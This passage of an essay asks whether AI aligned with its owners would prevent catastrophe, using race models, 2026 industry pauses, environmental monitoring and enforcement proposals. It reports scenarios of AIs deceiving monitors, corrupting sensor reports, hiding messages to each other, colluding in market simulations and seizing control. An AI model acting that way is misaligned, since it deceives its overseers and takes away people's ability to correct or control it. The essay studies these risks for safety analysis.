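Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each averages 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its average. Its AI also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but this matters mainly in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it lowers the average by only about 0.005.

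The team therefore cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same. Both stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a 50 per cent chance of disaster halves the value of winning and further cuts are no longer worth the added risk. Each team then gets a payoff of 0.25 on average, half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is at least 1. When µ is less than *en*, the chance of disaster is

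1 − µ/(*en*).

With µ = 1, this gives:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

If a disaster would kill everyone, an enmity of 0.5 means that a government ranks a rival's victory halfway between its own victory and its own death. Two such governments would take full precautions, but ten would run an 80 per cent risk of disaster. This supports Shulman's view that the number of parties that have to hold back matters a great deal.

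Even two teams are in danger if cutting corners helps much more than skill does. If µ were 0.1, for example, two teams with an enmity of only 0.2 would face a 75 per cent risk. The model also assumes that a fully careful team faces no risk at all, and that the teams choose their precautions once and can't bargain.

### When information makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, where a higher µ means that skill matters more. If neither team knows any capabilities, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 42 per cent.

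When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were more careful, the second team could gain by taking extra risks to overtake it. A leader ahead by 1 or more can choose full safety.

Honest AI advisers may not calm a race, because an adviser that warned its owner about the danger would also report how close the rival was, and knowing that can raise the risk. More information does not always make things worse. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when both capabilities are public. But the risk is lower still, at 50 per cent, when the teams know neither.

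### Races before and after alignment

The most natural reading of a disaster that careful teams would avoid is that an AI causes it by not doing what its makers want. A race that makes teams less careful can therefore prevent anyone from achieving intent alignment, which is a premise of the argument that intent alignment is enough.

Critch doesn't expect trillion-dollar technology companies to stop trying to make their AIs do what the companies want. Christiano worries that they will try and fail. He thinks many people will be reasonably happy with a misaligned AI that appears to do a good job, keeps the board satisfied and passes the best audits humans can perform. Commercial incentives may therefore not push companies to a safe level of alignment.

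Even if every team succeeds, other races can continue:

- Companies may put AIs in charge of power grids or hospitals before anyone has tested how those AIs behave together.
- Boards may cut back their meetings with AI chief executives to save time, as in Critch's story.
- Governments may give their officers less time to confirm an attack before retaliating, because they fear losing their weapons first.
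- Countries may build factories on Earth instead of waiting until they can build them in space.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter. In a race for industrial growth, every competitor's pollution does damage, so a careful winner can't protect the planet from the rest.

### Nuclear weapons, the climate and the ozone layer

Shulman expected great powers to treat the threat of extinction like nuclear war, not like climate change. They have avoided using nuclear weapons on one another, whereas carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. Governments did, however, act against another slow danger when they signed the ozone treaty.

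| | Nuclear war | Climate change | Ozone depletion | Production web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main parties | Two large arsenals and seven smaller ones | Nearly 200 governments, a few of them with very large emissions | A small number of chemical producers and their governments | Thousands of companies under a few powerful governments |
| Speed of harm | Minutes to days | Decades | Decades | Years or decades |
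| Certainty | Very high for a country under attack | High for warming, low for thresholds | High once scientists had confirmed the cause | Unknown |
| Visibility | Obvious | Gradual and mixed with ordinary weather | Measurable as a hole over Antarctica | Hidden at first by rising living standards |
| Cost of restraint | Low on an ordinary day | High, because most of the energy system must change | Low, because substitutes became available | High if rivals keep growing |

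The number of parties can't be the whole explanation. The United States and China produce more than two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so an agreement between just those two would have achieved a lot. Ozone depletion was also slow, but the remedy was cheap, and the treaty restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that didn't join. If Christiano is right that a habitable planet would cost an AI economy very little, the ozone treaty may be a better guide than either of Shulman's examples.

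Shulman's argument is stronger for disasters that would be fast and visible. A war between AI-controlled arsenals would resemble a nuclear war, and leaders would know they could die the same day. His argument is weaker for the production web, which resembles climate change because leaders might not feel threatened until the machines were too widespread to remove.

The nuclear record is also weak evidence that warnings would stop an AI race. Fear of death kept the superpowers from using their nuclear weapons on each other, but it did much less to stop them from arming, and they built about 70,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s. A race to build more powerful AI is more like building warheads than using them. It also brings profits and medical advances along the way, which warheads don't.

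A commenter in the discussion of Critch's stories drew a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. There were many near misses, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false. The commenter inferred that some strong pressure pushes governments away from the worst outcome. He thought it unrealistic to expect people to deploy transformative AI after many worsening accidents.

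But nobody would be discussing near misses if one of them had ended civilisation. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding war for the whole period. Survival so far is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk.

### Ten per cent, or less?

In the same discussion, Critch put the chance of a fatal "race-to-the-bottom" between two or more cultures this century at 10 per cent or higher. In such a race, cultures gradually give up control over their technology and let its economic activities become less safe, until humans die out against their will. He put the chance of a single AI system taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Both estimates were well below what he would have given about three years earlier, because computer scientists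 had started to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks. He still said that reasonably effective alignment with individual owners seemed to remove "a supermajority of the risk", though he gave no percentage.

These positions are closer than they sound, because Critch's scenario includes cultures losing control of their AIs, and Shulman also considered it a substantial possibility that rogue software from several companies or countries would be involved. Critch didn't say how much of his 10 per cent would remain if every AI were aligned with its owner, which we would need to know to judge whether intent alignment is enough. Neither man derived his estimate from a model, so the figures mainly show how seriously they took the danger.

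### What the AI companies did in 2026

Companies have since had to act on warnings of their own. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way when capabilities are public, taking only the precautions its lead allows.

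Developers showed more restraint that summer. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter in favour of "pacing the frontier". In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted, however, that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

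In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face attack also suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

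1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that outsiders can verify its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei said the second would need government support because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, which Critch had also pointed out.

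Rivals responded quickly, but mostly to the easiest part of the plan. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right," but neither endorsed the whole plan.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They also complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

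On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its files harder to steal, and was not responding to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

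*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and that Amodei promised to extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

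These companies gave up time and money when no law required it, showing more restraint than the simplest race model would predict. But the delays lasted weeks, and neither company stopped trying to build more powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that responsible companies can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers.

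Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set this example, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Events in 2026 partly support both views. OpenAI copied the promise to admit evaluators, but Anthropic had also made its willingness to pause depend on its lead.

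Both companies now want rules that cover their rivals. Amodei proposes federal legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold, so that careful developers aren't put at a disadvantage. These proposals suggest that neither company expects voluntary restraint to be enough.

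### What governments did

Governments have done less to slow the race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Both Trump and the newspaper responded to a warning about a shared danger by focusing on which country would come first.

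Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls and outside auditors, which could make it easier to see which companies are careful, but it can't force a careless company to stop.

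The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which scheduled their next exchange for November. Before a summit in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

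This is more contact than you would expect from the production web story, and it began before any catastrophe. But an incident channel doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI, and governments can stop using it when they need it most. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* notes that they made only limited use of it afterwards.

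American leaders may also overestimate how much of their lead they would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might not shrink. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the American government could slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty, but only while they were ahead.

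### Would a trusted AI be more convincing?

Defenders of the sufficiency argument can reply that the 2026 warnings were a poor test, because they came from people with obvious interests. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before Amodei's second essay, and a rule that slows everyone can benefit whichever company is ahead. A Chinese official also has little reason to take advice from an American chief executive. A warning from an AI that the official's own government had built and audited, as Shulman proposed, would be harder to dismiss.

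A trusted AI adviser could also give a more specific warning than Amodei's. He warned of serious risks that good choices could make very small, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The adviser might show him that nobody could, or show a president which of his decisions would kill him and when. Governments' refusal to slow down in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a precise warning of their own deaths.

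The companies' behaviour is stronger evidence, because Amodei and Altman had written the warnings themselves and still slowed down by only weeks at a time. OpenAI complained that it didn't know what its rivals were doing. An honest adviser that serves one company can't promise that the others will hold back, and if it reports that a rival is about to catch up, its owner may cut precautions further.

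Most of these pauses also came from doubts about whether the companies could align and secure their AIs. If every AI served its owner, much of that doubt would disappear, and owners would have one less reason to slow down. There would still be some reason for caution, since according to OpenAI's statement, an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were "perfectly aligned". But a company that trusts its AI completely will find it harder to justify a six-week delay to its shareholders, especially when the damage from weapons or industrial growth may still be years away.

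## Could aligned AIs monitor the environment and enforce its protection?

Owners who won't slow down after a warning might still obey a rule if somebody enforces it. An enforcer has to detect the damage, trace it to whoever caused it, report it, decide on a response and impose a penalty that exceeds the profit. An intent-aligned AI could help its owner with each step. But it will help only if its owner wants the damage to stop, and the owner of a polluting factory may want it to continue.

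### Ships that don't broadcast

Large ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, but captains can switch them off, and many fishing boats don't have to carry them. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Fernando Paolo and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognise ships in satellite images from 2017 to 2021, including radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. They compared the ships they detected with broadcast positions and found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from the public tracking data.

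Two studies in *Science* in 2025 used radar images to look for fishing in protected waters. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found very little industrial fishing in marine reserves that ban it, with about a ninth as many vessels per square kilometre as in unprotected waters. Raphael Seguin and colleagues studied coastal protected areas, many of which allow some fishing, and found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of them. Strict bans may therefore work, though governments may have put their strictest reserves where few people wanted to fish.

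A radar image shows where a ship is but not who owns it. Gases are even harder to trace, because the air mixes them. In 2018, atmospheric chemists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the ozone treaty, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, another team used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply.

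This precedent is encouraging because scientists caught a hidden treaty violation and a government then stopped it. But they took about six years to notice it, and an economy that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in that time. AIs could make the search much faster. They wouldn't need to be intent-aligned to do it, because intent alignment doesn't apply to a network that just recognises ships in pictures, though it starts to matter when an AI chooses where to look and whom to tell.

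### Five thousand methane alerts

Methane leaks show how far detecting environmental damage can be from stopping it. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellites to find large leaks and alerts the governments and companies responsible. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), UNEP's system uses more than 30 satellite instruments and has analysed over 1.3 million observations since 2023. AI models flagged 80 to 85 per cent of the confirmed leaks before an expert looked at them, and they let analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data. An analyst still checks every detection before UNEP sends an alert.

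By July 2026, UNEP had sent more than 5,000 methane alerts to 33 countries, and WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reported that only 13 per cent of alerts led to any response. This was still a great improvement, as Bonasia's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly* (2025) had put the share at 12 per cent, up from 1 per cent a year earlier.

Alerts lead to repairs less often than to responses. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed that companies or governments had dealt with 46 methane sources (Business News This Week, *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions*, 2026). That is less than one repair for every 100 alerts, but the share of leaks repaired is probably higher, because one leak can set off several alerts.

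The recipients of these alerts knew where the methane was coming from, and cost doesn't always explain why they did nothing. UNEP estimates that producers could prevent about half the methane from coal for steelmaking at a cost of roughly 1 per cent of the price of steel. The technology doesn't explain the inaction either, because every country gets its alerts from the same system, yet nine countries respond to all of them while most respond to few.

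An aligned AI could help a willing but overworked ministry by identifying the operator, drafting the repair order and sending reminders until someone fixed the pipe. It would do much less for a ministry that is reluctant to confront its oil company. UNEP has tried to make such ministries more willing to act by publishing each country's response rate since May 2026 (UNEP, *Knowledge and impact hub*, 2026). The number of countries that respond to at least 80 per cent of alerts rose from 10 in June to 13 in November.

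Ministers can ignore a methane leak without risking their own lives, so these figures probably understate how governments would respond to a threat of extinction. But a threat of extinction from industrial growth could look much like the methane alerts for most of its course, with thousands of separate reports that each describe a small part of the damage.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A monitor also has to report what it finds, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this depends on who the monitor works for. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing a client.

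Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in and around two cities and randomly chose 233 of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
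- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

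The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the source of the fee and how much to the engineers' checks. It does show that better reports can reduce pollution when a regulator can act on them, as Gujarat's could by ordering a plant to close.

An intent-aligned AI auditor that belongs to the factory is in the same position as the old auditors, and may be worse. A human auditor might refuse to falsify a reading out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI that only tries to do what the factory's owner wants has no such reason to refuse. Aligning it more closely with the owner would then make its reports less truthful. The AI has to serve the regulator instead, and the factory must not be able to choose it, retrain it or switch it off. Somebody should also repeat some of its measurements with different instruments and a different model,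 since two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

Honestly reported measurements are not enough without penalties. In Surat, one of the same two cities, Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan later studied 317 plants that all had to install continuous smoke monitors. About half of them also joined a market in which they needed a permit for every kilogram of particles they emitted and lost money if they didn't have enough permits. Those plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others, even though the regulator used the same kind of monitor for both groups.

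### Warnings first, then fines

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed features that the successful communities tended to have in common. The people who watched the resource either used it themselves or answered to those who did. Penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone on the common land out of season could demand saké from the offender and keep it. A small first penalty shows that the guards are paying attention without driving away a neighbour who broke the rules in a bad year.

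Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues propose similar institutions for AI agents in *Institutional AI* (2026). They doubt that training alone can keep agents aligned, and expect agents that look aligned individually to collude when they interact. They therefore want to design surroundings in which obeying the rules is each agent's best option. Their main tool is a governance graph, which charts the standings an agent can have and the evidence that moves it from one to another.

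In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents that ran two competing firms. In each round, both firms decided how much of each of two products to make. Firms in this position can collude without communicating if each takes over one product and leaves the other to its rival. The researchers ran 90 simulations with no rules, 90 with a ban on collusion written into the agents' instructions, and 90 with escalating penalties.

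In the simulations with penalties, a simple program checked the firms' public output figures for signs of collusion. A suspect firm got a warning, then a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension from the market. The firm could regain good standing by competing again. Everyone could see the rules, and the program recorded each decision in a log that nobody could alter.

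Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the simulations with no rules, 44.4 per cent of those with the written ban and 5.6 per cent of those with penalties. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. The program relied mostly on mid-level penalties, issuing 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

These results support Ostrom's idea, but only under easy conditions. There were only two firms, and they couldn't leave the market, bribe the program or appeal. The program also checked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms might have learned to avoid those patterns and still harm their customers. Most importantly, the program punished violations automatically, so the results don't show whether regulators would act on a report, which is where most governments fail with methane.

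Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when penalties deter. If *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty and *S* is the size of the penalty, then a firm that cares only about profit will obey when

*p* × *S* ≥ the extra profit from breaking the rule.

At the lake, an owner gains 7 by expanding. If every expansion leads to a fine, a fine of just over 7 is enough to deter expansion. If only 13 per cent of expansions lead to a fine, it has to exceed 7 ÷ 0.13, or about 54.

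The formula also implies that AI would help most by improving the weaker step, whether that is detection or punishment. If monitors detect 90 per cent of violations and officials punish 13 per cent of those reported to them, *p* is about 12 per cent. Perfect monitoring would raise *p* only to 13 per cent, while punishing half of the reported violations would raise it to 45 per cent.

Graduated penalties are weak against extinction because nobody can fine an owner after the fatal expansion. They can still work if the rules leave a margin. In the survival game, the sixth expansion is fatal but the fourth and fifth do no lasting harm, so a limit of three leaves time to warn and fine owners who exceed it. Such a limit isn't self-enforcing, so the owners would need an outside enforcer. They would also need to know roughly where the danger begins.

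### AIs that won't break the law for their owners

Enforcement would be easier if the AIs refused to commit the violations. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their owners tell them not to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that will break the law out of loyalty to their owners. Human employees may refuse an illegal order, resign or go to the police, which limits what a criminal employer can do, but an employer whose whole staff consists of perfectly loyal AIs doesn't face that limit.

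This proposal gives up part of intent alignment. If a factory owner orders a false emissions report, an AI that only tries to do what the owner wants will write it, while a law-following AI will refuse. Law-following AIs would therefore reduce the Gujarat auditors' problem, because even the factory's own AI would report truthfully wherever the law required it.

Law-following AI can't protect anything that the law doesn't. The companies in Critch's production web do most of their damage legally. Countries also have different laws, and no country's law covers the whole atmosphere. Some owners would prefer an AI that doesn't follow the law, and they could use it to undercut competitors whose AIs do. Legislatures would therefore have to keep environmental law up to date with a very fast economy and ban the use of lawless AIs.

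### A treaty with its own AI

No court can force the most powerful governments to keep their agreements. In the forecast *AI 2027*, the United States and China together design an AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their treaty. This duty takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain the AI. Factories make tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1, and each country replaces its old chips in stages so that neither gains by backing out halfway.

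For two governments that can't trust each other's promises, this would be an attractive solution. It is a physical version of the commitment through shared code that could make AI agents keep a bargain. But before switching the AI on, each government would have to verify several things:

1. The AI really aims to enforce the treaty and has no hidden loyalty to the other side.
2. The same AI is running on every chip, and the other side has no secret data centre full of old ones.
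3. The AI understands the treaty as both governments do, including in cases that the negotiators never considered.
4. The AI can actually stop a violation and won't start a war in the attempt.

In the forecast's darker ending, the AIs that negotiate the treaty are secretly misaligned, and Consensus-1 serves them. It covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases biological weapons to kill the people in its way.

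If the governments' own AIs were intent-aligned, they wouldn't plot against their owners like this, and they could do much of the checking. That makes the treaty AI one of the more promising ways for alignment to lead to survival. But once Consensus-1 was running, it would no longer be intent-aligned with anyone, since neither government could order it to override the treaty. Both could therefore trust it, but an error in the treaty, such as a limit on waste heat that was too high, might be impossible to correct unless the treaty itself said how to change it.

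### One reckless owner

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, doubts that enforcement could hold for long in a world with many powerful AIs. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he assumes researchers succeed in making AIs that follow their owners' instructions. As more and more people come to own AIs that can redesign themselves to become more capable, one owner eventually tells their AI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build factories underground or far from Earth and develop weapons until it had a plan that would work. Herd expects whoever attacks first to win, and he thinks that will tend to be the worst person, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

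Herd's attacker wants to rule the world, but the weapons or the retaliation could cause extinction. The danger grows with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 1 per cent chance per year of ordering such an attack, and defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks. With nine owners, the number of nuclear-armed states, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.09 per cent a year. With 1,000 owners, it is about 9.5 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a decade.

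Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, though he was thinking of misaligned AIs. As Herd summarises it, Byrnes focuses on vicious early attacks, such as setting off a nuclear war before anyone has strengthened society's defences. In another essay, which the commenter Max Ra quoted, Byrnes listed advantages that an out-of-control AI has over a well-behaved one. It can steal, lie and cause pandemics or blackouts, and it doesn't have to coordinate people who disagree. An AI that obeyed a reckless owner would have most of the same advantages over a law-following defender.

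One reader replied that if the first to attack wins, a responsible government with the first such AI could also act first and stop everyone else from building dangerous ones. Herd agreed that such a government could do this, but feared it would wait until acting had become much bloodier. He came to think that humanity could survive with a handful of powerful AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to coordinate. He mainly hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AI to enforce it, and share the benefits widely to win support.

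Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks such arguments underestimate the defenders. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the defenders' technology would advance too. If the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest could fill buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He also imagines tiny filters inside the body and instructions for adjusting people's immune systems as soon as anyone discovers a new pathogen. He prefers making potential victims harder to harm over trying to find and stop every attacker.

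Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that people don't usually build defences in time. He asked why nobody had made an AI that could talk people out of psychosis that other AIs had induced. He added that governments hadn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19. His objection is about what people choose to do rather than what technology could achieve, and the unanswered methane alerts are further evidence for it.

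Defenders are better placed to protect the environment than to stop weapons. An attacker might make a pathogen in a small laboratory, but overheating the planet takes an enormous amount of industry. Satellites can find that industry, and a government has time to respond before the harm is done. A few small violators would also do little damage, whereas a single pathogen might do a lot. But Buterin's filters wouldn't help if the whole atmosphere became too hot or lost its oxygen, so someone would still have to stop the factories.

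### When nobody can check the monitors

Even a government that wants to act depends on its sensors to detect harm. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes how such sensors might fail. As AIs take over factories, finance and defence, people stop understanding the details and judge the AIs by results. Early mistakes are easy to fix. When a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, people start auditing the auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the reports from it, so people add satellites and other checks.

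These measures work for years. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others record the tampering. When criminals start using drones to rob and kidnap people, new surveillance makes it possible to hold someone responsible for each attack. Treaties prevent the worst offences between countries, although nobody quite understands how they work.

But machines now build and run the sensors too. When people take a factory apart, they find components they can't identify, and they have to ask another AI whether the factory makes widgets or weapons. AIs that people train to look for danger always find some, so everyone learns to ignore them. In the end, machines break into the sensors, replace the data with good news so that no report ever mentions a problem, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

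This story shows that adding more sensors can't replace alignment, since people end up relying on AIs to interpret the sensors. It doesn't show that aligned monitors would fail, because the AIs in it aren't intent-aligned. Their real goal is that nobody ever reports trouble. Christiano also calls the story more pessimistic than his expectations, and thinks it would be much less frightening if the changes took 30 years instead of three.

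Even an honest AI might not know whether people are safe. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers an AI that has learned to predict what a camera will show. The picture could look fine because people are safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. If the AI learned only to predict the picture, it may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases, and then it couldn't report which one is true. The essay calls this situation extremely weird and says one could reasonably decline to call it an alignment failure. If it did arise, every AI could be trying to help its owner and still fail to warn them.

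Monitoring AIs directly has limits as well. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being watched, and other work in which agents hid messages to each other in ordinary text. He also cites a proof that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether an action will cause harm. That proof covers the worst case, and inspectors don't need such a method to count power stations or measure the temperature of the sea. Instruments that people can build and read for themselves would be especially valuable in a world like Christiano's, because people wouldn't have to trust an AI's reports.

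### Who would run the enforcement?

Most of these proposals need some authority that can tell an unwilling owner what to do:

| Proposal | What aligned AI could do | What a public authority would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alerts | Find the leak or the ship and draft the order | Make the owner repair the leak, or send a patrol boat |
| Independent audits | Take the readings and compare them | Choose, pay and check the auditor |
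| Graduated penalties | Apply published rules in the same way every time | Collect the fines and exclude repeat offenders |
| Law-following AI | Refuse illegal orders | Pass adequate laws and ban lawless AIs |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | Detect violations and block them | Agree on the terms and open every data centre to inspection |
| Filters and vaccines | Design and produce them | Pay for people who can't afford them |

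A small community can enforce environmental rules itself, as the villages Ostrom studied did, and a country can rely on its government. Global enforcement depends on agreements between governments, unless a few of them impose rules on the rest or hand enforcement to something like Consensus-1.

Any enforcer that could stop the most powerful company or country from building factories could also use that power for other things. Herd mentions universal surveillance by a group of cooperating AIs as one way to prevent attacks, and admits it would be "not a nice outcome" if it ended privacy. He hopes encryption could let the AIs look for weapons without revealing anything else, but doesn't know whether this is possible. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose a more modest protection. One part of their system detects violations, a separate part imposes penalties, and neither can do anything the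 published rules don't allow.

If the enforcing AIs are intent-aligned with whoever runs the authority, that person no longer needs police officers or soldiers who might refuse an unjust order. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following most important for AIs that exercise government power. A law-following AI would refuse to arrest a ruler's opponents illegally, but it would have no reason to refuse once the ruler had changed the law to allow the arrests.
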